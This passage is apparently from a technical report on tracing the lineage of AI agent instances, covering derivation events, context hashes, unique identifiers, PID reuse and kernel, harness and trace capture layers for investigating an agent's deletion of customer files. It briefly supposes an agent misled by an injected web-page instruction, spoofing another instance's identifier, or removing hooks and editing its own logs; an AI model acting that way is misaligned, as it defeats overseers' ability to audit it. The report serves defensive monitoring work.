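When the parent state is frozen, every branch starts from exactly the same files, which ordinary agent forks don't guarantee. A0 may keep editing while A2 works, so the conversation A2 inherited can describe files that have since changed. Claude Code can give a subagent a separate working copy of the repository, but by default that copy starts from the repository's default branch, not the commit the parent is using. The branch point of an agent fork should therefore include the state of the files as well as a position in the conversation.

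### Why one parent is not enough

Cai and colleagues assume that every subagent has exactly one parent, so the set *E* of parent-child links contains exactly one pair (*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) for each agent *a*ⱼ other than the root *a*₀. The agents therefore form a tree, provided all of them can be reached from the root. Cai and colleagues argue that sharing a subagent between parents is impractical because a conversation window keeps its information separate.

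The assumption works well for creators, since normally one instance makes the call that starts another. It doesn't work for the information an instance starts with, which can have several sources:

- **Earlier turns.** A process fork copies the parent as it is at that moment. KVTether's `fork` operation takes an end point, so a child can receive only the first part of a conversation. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to agents, would add session forks and perhaps later let them start at a chosen message.
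- **Other machines.** If a copy of a saved session runs on a second computer alongside the original, it inherits the whole conversation, but neither kernel records a parent link.
- **Several instances.** A0 can collect reports from five subagents and put them all into the task text of a sixth. The sixth has one creator and at least six sources of information.
- **Instances with no family link.** A Claude Code subagent can have a memory directory that lasts across conversations. The harness puts up to the first 200 lines of its main file into the system prompt, so a subagent may start with notes from a namesake that finished last month.

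In a shell pipeline of three Quine agents, each agent after the first reads the output of the one before it. The process tree shows the three as siblings, but the third agent's input depends on the work of the first two.

Lineage needs two kinds of link. Creator links form a tree, or several trees if there are several roots. Source links show where an instance's information came from, and adding them turns the trees into a graph. If each instance is a single node, the graph will contain cycles, because A0 gives A1 a task and A1 gives A0 a report. PASS had the same problem with files and solved it with versions. For agents, message numbers can serve as versions. A1 started from A0 at message 9 and reported back to A0 at message 17, so the two versions of A0 are separate nodes and the links between them and A1 don't form a cycle.

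### The derivation event

The harness should write one derivation event whenever a new instance begins, before the child makes its first model call. Besides the child's identifier and the time, the event needs these fields:

- **Creator:** the instance, person or scheduled job that caused the new instance to exist. This never changes, even if another process or agent later supervises the child.
- **Kind of derivation:** start, spawn, fork or separately running copy, according to what the child received.
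- **Branch point:** the creator's latest message at the time of the call, the last message copied (if any), and the starting state of the files.
- **Hash of inherited context:** a short fingerprint of the exact text the child took over.
- **Other sources:** any other instances, instruction files or memory files that supplied part of the starting context.
- **Task text:** the full message that gave the child its job.
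- **Model and settings:** the values in force after all overrides.
- **Tools and permissions:** likewise, the set the child actually received.

A simple way to compute the hash is to chain it. Let *H* be a standard hash function such as SHA-256, *s* the system prompt and tool definitions, and *m*ᵢ the *i*th message. Then

*h*₀ = *H*(*s*) and *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two values in a fixed format. A child forked after message *k* gets *h*ₖ. Changing, removing or reordering anything up to that message produces a different value. When compaction replaces a message in the middle, the harness has to recompute every hash after it. KV caches have the same constraint, since changing one message makes the stored results for all later messages unusable.

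The hash identifies the inherited text but not the child, because two forks from the same point have the same hash. If the parent's transcript is lost, the hash can't restore it and can only be used to check a copy found elsewhere. The hash also doesn't prove who created the event, which would require a signature.

Here are the events for A1 and A2, with details invented where the example left them open. Suppose A0 starts A1 to count files and later forks A2 to clean up.

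| Field | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | A0 | A0 |
| Kind of derivation | Spawn | Fork |
| Branch point | A0 at message 9, no messages copied, files at commit c1 | A0 at message 14, messages 1–14 copied, files at commit c1 |
| Hash of inherited context | None | *h*₁₄ of A0 |
| Other sources | Project instruction file, with its own hash | None beyond A0's context |
| Task text | "Count the files in each customer folder and report the totals." | "Go ahead with the cleanup." |
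| Model and settings | Smaller model, low effort | A0's model, high effort |
| Tools and permissions | Read and search, no approval needed | All of A0's tools, including the shell, with A0's permissions |

Unlike A1's task, A2's makes almost no sense without the 14 messages before it. An investigator can recompute the chain through message 14 from A0's transcript and compare the result with *h*₁₄. If they match, A2 inherited those messages, and any instruction about customer files should be among them.

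The events also help rule out A1, which process logs alone could not do. A1 had no shell tool, so it could not have issued the shell command through the harness, assuming the harness enforced A1's tool list. A1's report reached A0 at message 17, after the fork, so A2 did not inherit it. If the report had arrived at message 12, it would have been part of A2's starting context, and the investigator would need to read it.

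Recording this much seems to take little code or time. Fu and colleagues added their operations to six harnesses with 26 to 216 lines of code each, and recording an operation took less than 100 microseconds. In Codex, registering the parent of a forked subagent took four lines beyond the shared code. For two commercial agents, they reconstructed the events from existing logs of message updates, context relationships and terminations, which suggests that some harnesses already store much of what is needed. But KVTether records these events to manage a cache. Its operations don't cover task text or permissions, and the evaluation measured speed, cost and cache use but didn't test whether the parent links were correct.

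A3 is harder to record because no single harness has all the information. The harness in the container can log A3's task, model and tools, but it can record A3's creator only if the job that A2 queued included A2's identifier.

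## Giving each instance an identifier that is never reused

An identifier for A2 is useful in the queued job only if nothing else ever gets the same one. PIDs don't meet this requirement because the kernel reuses them, sometimes within minutes.

### How a PID comes to refer to two processes

Linux gives each new process the next free number after the last one it issued. When it reaches the maximum, the Linux kernel wraps back to a low starting point, which Debian's *pid.c* sets at 300. The usual limit is 32,768, and according to Baeldung an administrator can raise it to 4,194,304. At *r* new processes per second, a range of *N* numbers lasts about *N*/*r* seconds. With 200 new processes per second:

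- 32,768 / 200 ≈ 164 seconds
- 4,194,304 / 200 ≈ 20,972 seconds, or about 5.8 hours

Threads use numbers from the same range, so the numbers can wrap sooner on a busy machine. systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on many Linux machines, sets the limit to its maximum to make PID collisions "less likely", according to a comment in its *50 pid max* configuration file. At the rate above, the numbers would still wrap about four times before the customer complained the next day.

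Reuse can make a log server attach a child to the wrong parent when it rebuilds the tree. Suppose the smaller limit applies on the first machine and its sensor misses one short process:

| Time | Event | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A backup tool starts as PID 5310 and exits five seconds later | Start only |
| 10:02:44 | A2's shell command starts as PID 5310 and runs for 40 milliseconds | No |
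| 10:02:44 | The shell starts PID 5311, which queues the job | Yes, with parent 5310 |

The server looks for the latest process numbered 5310 and finds the backup tool, so the log lists the backup tool as the job's parent. If the sensor had also logged the backup tool's exit, the server could have rejected the match, since a process can't start a child after it has exited. The job would then have no recorded parent, which is much better than having a wrong one that makes the record look complete.

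Some monitors built for agents have the same weakness. Agent Assembly's *aa-ebpf*, an early release, keeps one table entry per PID. A new process that reuses a PID overwrites the old entry, and the code deletes a process's entry when it exits. To find a process's ancestors, the code looks up each parent's PID in turn, for at most five levels. If another process has reused a parent's PID, the code returns that process as the ancestor without an error. The entries include timestamps, but the lookup never compares them.

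### Remedies for processes

Operating systems and security tools offer several better identifiers, each with its own limits:

| Identifier | Where it is unique | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PID and start time | One machine until it restarts, in practice | The pair can recur after a restart or on another machine |
| PID, start time and boot identifier | Across machines and restarts | Tools that round the time differently won't match |
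| Sysmon's ProcessGuid | A Windows domain | Other tools can't reliably compute it |
| Linux pidfd | Always refers to one process | It is a live handle, so a log can't store it |
| pidfd inode number | One machine until it restarts | It needs a recent kernel, and the number can recur after a restart |
| State attached to the kernel's process object | One process | The kernel discards it when the process exits |

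A process can be identified by its PID, its start time and the machine's boot identifier. Linux measures start times in hundredths of a second since boot, so two processes in the same boot could share a PID and start time only if Linux went through the whole range of PIDs within a hundredth of a second, which is very unlikely. But machines start their services in much the same order at every boot, so a service could plausibly get the same PID and start time in two different boots. The boot identifier, a random value that Linux generates at each boot, distinguishes those two processes.

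Sysmon, Microsoft's event logger for Windows, gives each process a ProcessGuid. *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024) describes this identifier as unique across a domain, a group of centrally managed Windows machines. It lets analysts match events correctly after Windows reuses a PID. Microsoft's documentation doesn't give the format, but a user worked out most of it in the forum post *Structure of process GUIDs used in Sysmon ETW events*. The value seems to contain part of the machine's identifier, the creation time in seconds, a process counter and a part the user couldn't explain.

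An event in Red Canary's *process creation* supports this reading of the time. Its ProcessGuid begins `0bd59c11-e7ea-62fb`, and swapping the second and third groups gives the hexadecimal number 62fbe7ea, which is 18:54:34 UTC on August 16, 2022, the same second as the event's own timestamp. The format has changed at least once, though, so it's risky for other software to depend on it. According to Techbrunch's *Process Events*, Sysmon generates the value when it logs the event. Windows has no copy of it, so an analyst with logs from a second tool has to go back to matching on PID and time.

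A pidfd is a file descriptor that refers to a process. A signal sent through a pidfd can't reach a different process that has since taken the same PID. But the pidfd doesn't reserve the PID, as *what is a pidfd* explains, so the kernel can reuse the PID once the process is gone.

A parent can fork and then request a pidfd using the child's PID, but according to the Linux man page *pidfd_open(2)*, the pidfd is guaranteed to refer to the right process only under certain conditions. For instance, another part of the program must not have already collected the child's exit status, because that frees the PID for reuse. If the conditions don't hold, the parent should use clone with the CLONE_PIDFD flag, which creates the process and returns the pidfd in one step.

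Since Linux 6.9, each pidfd has had a 64-bit inode number that a log can store. According to systemd's *sd_pidfd_get_inode_id(3)*, this number reliably identifies a process "for the current boot". On 32-bit machines, the ordinary way of reading it returns only 32 bits, which can repeat; Linux 6.14 added another way to read it. Poettering, a systemd developer, recommends storing the PID, inode number and boot identifier together. Before acting on the process later, a program opens a pidfd from the PID and checks that the inode number matches. Storing all three values is probably the best choice for new Linux logs, since any tool on the machine can read them while the process is alive.

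**Kernel object state.** A monitor can also attach its data to the kernel's record of a process instead of to a PID. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers this as one of two ways to store state. A later process with the same PID has a new kernel record, so it can't inherit the old data. But the kernel deletes the data when the process exits, so the monitor must log anything an investigator will need before then.

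### Who issues an agent's identifier, and when

Agent instances and processes don't match one to one, so none of these values can identify an instance. The harness has to issue a separate identifier.

The harness should choose the identifier, not the model. Two forks with the same context may well produce the same "random" string, and a web page could contain a hidden instruction to use another instance's identifier. The harness should also add the identifier to each event. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to messages between agents. In this Amazon system for running agents, the tool for sending messages has no sender field for the model to fill in, because the software supplies the sender.

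The identifier has to exist before the instance does anything, because the derivation event includes it. If that event is recorded too late, the link between the instance and its parent can be lost. *ProvMark* (2019), which compared several provenance tools for processes, found this problem in SPADE. SPADE reads Linux's audit log, which reports a system call when the call finishes, and a vfork call finishes only after the child has acted. SPADE therefore received records of the child's actions before the record of its creation, and its graph did not link the child to its parent. A harness that logs tool calls only when they return would have the same problem, because a call that waits for its subagent to finish would be logged after everything the subagent did.

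The harness can put A2's identifier in an environment variable when it runs a shell command. All the command's descendants will normally inherit the variable, which helps to attribute them to A2. But if one of them is another harness, it might use A2's identifier for its own instance. systemd had a similar problem with a variable that indicates which open files a service has received. Poettering (2010) explained on a mailing list that a second variable gives the PID of the intended process, and that a process should ignore the first variable unless that PID is its own. A new agent harness can record the inherited identifier as the creator and issue a fresh one for its own instance.

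An instance must keep the same identifier for as long as it counts as the same instance under the continuing-history rule, even if it moves to another machine. After the instance is deleted, no other instance may receive that identifier, because old logs will still use it to refer to the deleted one.

Copied sessions are the difficult case because their files contain the original's identifier, and nothing obvious would prompt the harness to change it. L3M reduces the risk of duplicate identifiers within one shared store. It allows only one writer per agent log and, before each addition, checks that the log hasn't changed since the last check. A second writer causes a conflict, which would be a good time to stop and issue a new identifier. The check doesn't help if somebody copies the whole store.

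### Random and time-ordered identifiers

If *n* instances each get a random identifier from *N* possible values, the chance that at least two match is about

1 − e^(−*n*(*n*−1)/(2*N*)).

For 100,000 instances with 32-bit identifiers, *N* is about 4.29 billion and the exponent is about −1.16, so the chance of a collision is about 69 percent. The chance is this high, even though 100,000 is far smaller than *N*, because 100,000 instances make about 5 billion pairs, and any pair could share an identifier.

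A standard random UUID has 122 random bits. The chance that any two instances share an identifier is about 1 in 10²⁷ for 100,000 instances and about 1 in 10¹³ for a trillion. Harnesses on different machines can therefore issue identifiers without consulting a central register or one another.

Using random numbers as identifiers assumes that they are generated independently. Forking a process copies the state of any random number generator in its memory, so the parent and child can then produce identical values. Restoring the same virtual machine snapshot twice can cause the same problem. The harness should get new random bits from the operating system for each identifier.

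A time-ordered identifier starts with the creation time. UUID version 7 has 48 bits for the time in milliseconds and 74 random bits, which are enough because only identifiers created in the same millisecond can collide. An investigator can sort the identifiers by creation time and read the time from each one, as with the ProcessGuid. But the order is only as accurate as the machines' clocks, so a child on another machine can appear older than its parent.

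Shortening identifiers can make them ambiguous again. If a dashboard shows only the first eight hexadecimal characters of a random UUID, it shows 32 bits, which carries the 69 percent risk of a duplicate given above. In a version 7 UUID, those characters are the start of the timestamp and change only about every 66 seconds, so all the subagents from one burst of work could look identical.

### Hierarchical names

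A third option is to put an instance's ancestry in its identifier. *Effective Marking Equivalence Checking in Systems with Dynamic Process Creation* (2013) defines process identifiers as sequences of positive whole numbers. If A0's identifier is 1, its first two children are 1.1 and 1.2, and the first child of 1.2 is 1.2.1. One process is an ancestor of another if the other's sequence starts with its own. Each parent needs only a counter for its own children, but the counter must never go backwards. If someone restores A0 from an old backup, it could issue 1.2 again.

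L3M uses readable names in the same way. The agent `alice/main` can start a child called `alice/main/worker`, whose stored data and working directory are kept under its parent's, so a parent can read all its descendants' records with one search for names that begin with its own. The name doesn't depend on a running process, so an agent keeps it while asleep. An append-only ledger also records which agent started which, and an agent's parent never changes.

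The main benefit for an investigator is that a single surviving log line shows the whole chain of creators. With random identifiers, one lost derivation event breaks the chain. But names get longer with each level, and anyone who sees one learns who created the agent. Readable names are also more likely to be reused, and a second `worker` created next month needs a different name.

An instance with several parents is harder to name because a path can show only one of them. For the subagent that received five reports in its task text, the path includes only the creator. In L3M, a new agent can fork from any point in another agent's log, so the agent that supplied its history may not be the one above it in the tree, and a name like `alice/main/worker` can't show both links.

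Reusing one source's identifier would be worse than leaving out the other sources. *Distributed Tracing for Cascading Changes of Objects in the Kubernetes Control Plane* (2024) examined this choice in Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. Its tracing method labels each change, and sometimes two changes merge. If the merged change keeps the label β and the log notes that β has replaced α, a search for α also returns events labeled β from before the merge, which had nothing to do with α. Giving the merged change a new label avoids this.

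The safest design uses a random or time-ordered identifier as the key and stores the creator and sources in the derivation event. It can also include a path as a convenient label, but investigators shouldn't treat the path as the full ancestry.

### Four identifiers for four questions

A lineage record needs separate identifiers for the instance, session, process and model. The instance identifier shows which run acted, and the session identifier locates the saved conversation. The process identifier matches the event to the endpoint log, and the model identifier shows which version produced the request.

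Windows gives each logon session an identifier, separate from process identifiers, that is unique until the next restart. *HADES* (2024) uses this session identifier to trace attacks across machines. Without it, one mail server would have had 7,364 links to other machines after a day, though the real attack involved only 4.

The choice of identifier can also change what automated analysis finds. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested attack detectors on provenance graphs with different naming rules. Some rules identified a process by its program's path alone, others by path and PID, and the rules for network connections varied too. One detector, Magic, scored between 52.93 and 81.06 percent depending on the rule, on a measure where guessing scores 50. But more detail wasn't always easier to use. In a real mining attack, another detector correctly flagged 27,329 nodes that came from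 only 112 distinct entities, because each run of a program had its own node. Agent records should therefore include the name of the subagent's definition as well, so that an analyst can group the runs of `code-reviewer` and still tell them apart.

Here are the four identifiers for the deleted file, with short invented values in place of full ones. Each process entry gives the boot identifier, PID and inode number.

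| Instance | Session | Process | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: `i-52c8` | `s-01` | `b1`, 4120, 70211 | `large-1` |
| A1: `i-9be0` | `s-01` | `b1`, 4120, 70211 | `small-1` |
| A2: `i-e417` | `s-01` | `b1`, 4120, 70211 | `large-1` |
| A3: `i-03da` | `s-02` | `b2`, 77, 9034 | `large-1` |
| A0, resumed the next day: `i-52c8` | `s-01` | `b1`, 31877, 17350622 | `large-2` |

Only the instance column reliably separates A0, A1 and A2. The last row is still A0, although its process and model are new. A2's shell command gets its own process identifier, and the harness logs it with `i-e417` as the requesting instance. For A3, the PID may differ inside the container, but the inode number is the same inside and outside.

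The queued job should therefore contain `i-e417`. If it contains only "4120", the harness in the container can't identify the instance that created A3, and by the next day the number may belong to an unrelated program.

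## Choosing where to capture lineage events

Only the harness has the identifier `i-e417` when A2's command runs, so only the harness can put it in the queued job. But the harness has no record of what the command does next, because those effects go through the kernel. A complete lineage record therefore needs events from more than one capture layer (a place in the system where software observes events). The options, from the kernel upward, are security-module hooks, system-call auditing, eBPF probes, Windows event tracing, harness hooks and application traces.

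### Security hooks and system-call auditing

When a program tries to open a file on Linux, the kernel finds the file, checks the ordinary permissions and then runs a series of hooks. At each hook, a security module can refuse the request. These hooks are part of the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework, which SELinux uses to enforce access rules on many servers. A provenance recorder can use the same hooks to log requests instead of deciding whether to allow them.

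Auditing captures events at the system-call boundary instead. An administrator gives Linux's audit system rules, and the kernel logs each matching call with its arguments, result and the PIDs of the caller and its parent. The main attraction of auditing is that it works on a standard kernel.

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier et al.) argues that LSM hooks give a more complete record than auditing. Linux has several system calls that do nearly the same thing. For example, `read` and `pread64` both read from an open file, but `pread64` also takes a position in the file, so an audit-based recorder needs extra code to produce equivalent records for the two. An LSM hook runs when a process accesses the file, whichever call it used. Auditing can also miss work submitted through io_uring, which lets a program queue many operations in shared memory without a separate system call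 for each.

Hooks also have gaps. The kernel's developers designed them for access control, and Pasquier and colleagues cite later research showing that the hooks don't cover every flow of information. The team wrote a patch to address this. A hook also runs before the operation it controls, so it can show that the kernel allowed a deletion but not whether the deletion succeeded, which an audit record does include.

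### CamFlow

CamFlow is the recorder that Pasquier and colleagues built on LSM. Some of the same people had worked on PASS, which they describe as unmaintainable almost from the start. CamFlow captures an event in four steps:

1. When the kernel creates an object, such as a process, file or socket, an LSM hook attaches a small block of provenance data to it.
2. When a process accesses the object, CamFlow's hook runs after those of the other security modules, so it doesn't log requests that they refuse.
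3. CamFlow checks the event against its capture policy.
4. If the policy allows it, CamFlow writes a record to a memory buffer. A program outside the kernel reads the buffer and converts the records to the W3C's PROV format.

LSM has a hook for incoming network packets but none for outgoing ones, so CamFlow captures outgoing packets with NetFilter, Linux's packet-filtering framework. CamFlow identifies each packet by fields that normally stay the same in transit, such as the addresses, ports and sequence number. Two machines running CamFlow can usually match a packet by these fields, although a router that rewrites addresses makes this harder.

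Each node in CamFlow's graph is one version of an object. Suppose a process reads a file, sends the contents to a server and updates the file with the reply. The graph has two versions of the file and three of the process, because reading the file and receiving the reply each start a new version of the process. A graph built this way has no cycles, whereas PASS had to find cycles and merge their nodes.

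Shared memory is harder to capture because the kernel can't observe each read and write once two processes map the same memory. CamFlow treats anything flowing into or out of either process as also flowing into or out of the shared memory, which avoids missing links but can add false ones.

**Cost.** The team measured individual operations in 2017 on a machine with a laptop processor:

| Operation | Without CamFlow | Recording the whole system | Selective mode |
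|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 110 µs | 116 µs (6%) | 112 µs (2%) |
| exec | 287 µs | 296 µs (3%) | 289 µs (under 1%) |
| Open and close a file | 0.88 µs | 1.59 µs (80%) | 1.04 µs (18%) |
| Create a 10 KB file | 9.81 µs | 11.41 µs (16%) | 10.9 µs (11%) |
| Delete a 10 KB file | 5.70 µs | 6.12 µs (7%) | 6.08 µs (6%) |

The 80 percent overhead for opening and closing a file amounts to 0.71 microseconds. Building a Linux kernel took 2 percent longer, a simulated mail server took 11 percent longer, and in the worst case, one operation on the Redis database lost 22 percent of its throughput. An agent that waits seconds for each model response would probably not slow down noticeably, though a busy database on the same server might. The selective column includes only the overhead of attaching data and checking the policy. Recording a process that the policy selects would add more.

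**Selective capture.** An administrator can set CamFlow to *track* a program or file, recording everything that flows into or out of it. The *propagate* setting also tracks whatever receives information from the target. Marking an object *opaque* excludes it, and filters leave out whole types of nodes or edges. In a test that downloaded one web page, leaving out directories and permission checks cut the record by about 20 percent, from 12.45 to 9.98 kilobytes.

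Pasquier and colleagues warn that a tailored record may no longer be complete. The sample configuration on the CamFlow project's website, for example, filters out environment variables, where a harness might put A2's identifier. It also marks the program file of bash, a common shell, as opaque. An administrator who copied this configuration could lose both A2's shell command and A2's identifier.

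**Application logs.** CamFlow can also accept disclosed provenance. If a program writes its log to a special file, CamFlow attaches each line to the version of the process that wrote it. The team demonstrated this with a web server's log. A harness could write to this file that `i-e417` had requested a shell command, which would put the instance's identifier in the kernel's graph. However, CamFlow cannot check that the line is true.

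Building on LSM made CamFlow much easier to maintain than PASS. It changed 9 existing kernel files, compared with 87 for PASS. Moving CamFlow from Linux 4.4.38 to 4.9, its largest upgrade in a ten-week period, required changes to 17 lines of its own code. But CamFlow still needs a custom kernel. The project offers ready-made packages only for Fedora, describes itself as academic and says it lacks the resources for extensive testing. Most companies would probably hesitate to install it on every server.

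### Agent-Warden

A recorder that uses eBPF does not need the custom kernel, because a standard kernel can load its monitoring programs while running. The method is now fairly mature. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, released version 1.0.0 of an eBPF tool that collects traces from Linux applications without changes to their source code. Agent-Warden, from September 2026, also uses eBPF and tracks the agent's influence through processes and files. Unlike AgentSight, it does not monitor the model.

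Agent-Warden starts by marking the agent's process. Cui and colleagues define four rules for passing the mark on:

- **Process to child.** A child inherits its parent's mark at a fork or clone. A process that calls exec keeps its mark.
- **Process to file.** When a marked process writes to a regular file, the file becomes marked. Renaming the file doesn't remove the mark.
- **File to process.** When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process becomes marked.
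- **Child to parent at exit.** When a marked child exits, Agent-Warden links it to its parent and marks the parent too, on the assumption that the parent may have used the child's results.

Let τ be a row of zeros and ones, with a one for each marked process or file. An event that passes influence from *i* to *j* gives a matrix *C* with a single one, in row *i* and column *j*. The new row is

τ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ∨ (τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ *C*⁽ᵗ⁾),

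where ∨ means "or" and ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "or" in place of addition. After the event, *j* has a mark if it already had one or if *i* did. No event removes a mark, so a scheduler that reads one marked file stays marked, and so does every job it starts afterwards.

Instead of building these matrices, Agent-Warden updates one mark per event and sends the new edge to a program outside the kernel, which assembles the graph. Its probes run when a read, write or rename returns, so failed attempts leave no edge.

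It can store the marks in two ways. Warden-Hash keeps them in a table organized by PID. It works on older kernels, but it has to delete old entries itself and handle reused PIDs. Warden-Local attaches each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file, so a file's mark is lost when the kernel drops that record from memory, which happens at a restart and can happen when memory runs short.

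Cui and colleagues ran a scripted task with both Agent-Warden and Langfuse, a platform that records application traces. An agent started a script, which wrote `intermediate_config.tmp` and then renamed it `target_cpuinfo`. An unrelated monitoring script later read the renamed file and wrote to its own log. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain. Langfuse recorded the agent's part but did not link the file to the monitoring script, because the file had no trace identifier and the monitoring script sent no data to Langfuse.

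Langfuse can link programs that pass a trace identifier to one another, so the comparison is fair as long as nobody takes it to show a defect in Langfuse. Cui and colleagues make the same point.

The researchers repeated the task 30 times with each storage method on each of two machines and inspected every graph by hand. Agent-Warden produced the expected chain in all 120 runs. But they had designed the chain to produce the graph they expected, so the result mainly shows that the software applies its own rules reliably. The test doesn't show how many links Agent-Warden would miss, or wrongly add, in an agent's unscripted work.

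The overhead was low. A workload that repeated process creation, file access and renaming 1,000 times ran 0.2 to 3.5 percent slower on average over 90 rounds:

| Machine | Warden-Hash | Warden-Local |
|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | 0.2% ± 1.2 | 1.1% ± 1.4 |
| ARM64 | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 3.5% ± 0.4 |

On the x86-64 machine, the variation between rounds was larger than the average slowdown, so speed is a weak reason to prefer Warden-Hash on a kernel that supports both.

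Agent-Warden's main limit is coverage. It doesn't track memory-mapped files, sockets or asynchronous I/O through io_uring. Pipes are also left to future work, although shell commands use them constantly to pass output from one program to the next. Agent-Warden doesn't track file deletion, so A3's deletion would leave no edge. Because all threads in a process share one mark, it can't tell A0, A1 and A2 apart.

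### Event tracing on Windows

On Windows, the equivalent source is Event Tracing for Windows (ETW). Components called providers send events to tracing sessions, which monitoring tools read. Kernel providers report process starts, file access and network connections. An application can also be a provider, so a harness could send its instance identifiers through ETW, and one tool could collect them along with the kernel events.

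Events from application providers are less trustworthy than events from kernel providers because they come from inside the application's own process, where other code can suppress them. That code can't suppress kernel events this way, but as on Linux, kernel events identify a process rather than an agent instance.

### Harness hooks and PROV-AGENT

Hook scripts like Claude Code's are the easiest way to record what happens inside a harness. A script that runs when a subagent starts can write a derivation event before the subagent does anything. However, the script can record only what the harness passes to it, and anyone who can edit the settings, possibly including the agent itself, can remove it.

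Changing the harness's own code gives access to everything, but each harness needs its own changes. Fu and colleagues showed that the code can be short, but maintaining it is more work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that instrumenting each new agent framework and maintaining the instrumentation takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

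*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) shows what a harness-level graph can contain. It extends the W3C PROV vocabulary so that an AI agent is a type of PROV agent, and each tool run and model call is an activity. A model call uses a prompt and produces a response. The *wasInformedBy* relation links a tool run to the model calls it relied on, so an investigator can trace a bad result back to the prompt behind it.

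Two additions to a program's code collect the data. A decorator, which is a line placed above a Python function to extend it, records a tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the model records the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings.

The team applied this to metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several control decisions, a scoring routine rates them, and a language model picks one. That choice feeds into the next layer, so an error at layer 2 can spread through the rest of the part. An engineer can use the graph to retrieve the prompt and response behind the decision at layer 2 and find every later decision that depended on it.

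The evaluation was preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the team ran its queries on a workflow that imitated the real one. The paper does not report overhead or the number of missing events. One query for the reasoning behind a decision returns the model's response, which is useful evidence but may not be the true reason.

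PROV-AGENT also records limited information about lineage. It creates an agent entry when a tool server starts, and the entry contains only an ID and a name. If A1 and A2 used the same server, their tool calls would appear to come from one agent. The paper describes no relation for spawning or forking. If a tool runs a script, the decorator records the tool's arguments and output but not the files that the script changed. CamFlow could record those changes, and since both systems extend PROV, joining their graphs should be fairly easy if the harness also logs process identifiers.

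### Application traces and OpenTelemetry's conventions

An application trace is a tree of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call, and has a start time, an end time, its own ID and the ID of its parent span. A trace can cover several programs on different machines if each passes the IDs to the next.

OpenTelemetry has conventions for naming these spans in generative AI software. In a typical trace, an `invoke_agent` span sits above `chat` spans for model calls and `execute_tool` spans for tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also defines fields for the agent's ID, name and version, and for the conversation ID. It recommends marking an agent that runs in its caller's process as `INTERNAL` and a remote one as `CLIENT`. An investigator who finds an agent marked `INTERNAL` can skip searching the endpoint log for a separate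 agent process.

Several details make the conventions insufficient for lineage by themselves:

- **The agent ID may not identify an instance.** The example value begins with `asst_`, the prefix OpenAI has used for a saved assistant, and many runs can use the same assistant. The harness should add its own instance identifier.
- **A fork looks like a spawn.** A1 and A2 would each produce an `invoke_agent` span, and no standard field shows that A2 inherited 14 messages.
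- **Content is optional.** Instrumentation leaves out system instructions and messages unless someone turns them on.
- **Traces may be samples.** Many companies keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. This works for measuring average speed, but an investigator needs the one trace that contains the deletion.
- **Spans usually arrive late.** Tracing software normally sends a span when the operation ends. If the harness crashes while a subagent is running, the subagent's span may never arrive, so the harness should log the derivation event separately and immediately.

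The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes for generative AI in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One renamed the field for the model provider, and another split `invoke_agent` into remote and in-process spans. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project has since moved these conventions to their own repository, which TrueFoundry describes as still in development.

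In *Day 29｜展望*, Fngi (2026) reported the same status in October and found the conventions for cooperating agents less mature than those for single model calls. Fngi also warned that a renamed field can make a dashboard drop data without an error. A lineage search could then miss an ancestor. Storing the conventions' version with each event would help, as would keeping essential lineage fields under names the company controls.

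Despite this, support is spreading. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes built-in tracing in the OpenHands agent and export options in Goose and OpenClaw. It recommends giving each subagent its own trace and recording a link to the parent's trace at the spawn, much like a derivation event. In July 2026, a new version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, standardized the names of the fields that carry trace IDs, so a trace can now follow a tool call into the tool's server. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* covers passing the same IDs to child processes.

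Model providers are also starting to supply traces. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta of trace export in October. If the provider's servers produce some of these spans, an investigator could use them to check a harness's own record of its model calls.

### Acts without reasons, and reasons without all the acts

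The argument for recording in the kernel is that everything a local program does to files, processes and the network has to pass through it. An agent can write a script that downloads and runs a second script, which deletes a directory. The harness log may contain only the command that ran the first script. A kernel recorder can log every step, in any programming language, and it works for every harness on the machine. Cui and colleagues go further and treat the harness as untrusted, since a bug or an injected instruction could make its log misleading.

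However, a kernel record contains only actions. Spawning A1 changed data in the memory of process 4120, and no hook or probe at the system-call boundary can identify that change as a new agent. The kernel also records a deletion the same way whether the instruction came from a customer or a malicious web page. If a tool runs on the model provider's servers, the local kernel handles at most some encrypted network traffic.

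The harness can record the instance, the task text and the model's request, but it misses many of the actions that follow. A misled model does not by itself make the harness's log unreliable, so the objection about trust is weaker than it first appears. If a web page tricks A2 into running a harmful command, ordinary code in the harness still logs the command and the instance that requested it. The log does become unreliable if the agent can edit the log file, the settings or the harness itself.

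Using both layers also lets an investigator check one record against the other. The kernel's list of processes that 4120 started should match the tool calls in the harness log. A process without a matching tool call may be harmless, such as a helper that the harness starts for itself, but someone should look at it.

A company that can build only one new recorder should put it in the harness. Many companies already run an endpoint sensor that logs process starts, and later analysis cannot reliably recover the boundaries between instances if the harness never recorded them.

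| Layer | Choose it for | Don't rely on it for | Who can switch it off | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSM hooks, as in CamFlow | File, process and network activity, whichever system call caused it | Agent instances, or proof that an operation succeeded | An administrator with audit-control rights | A custom kernel, with new patches for each release |
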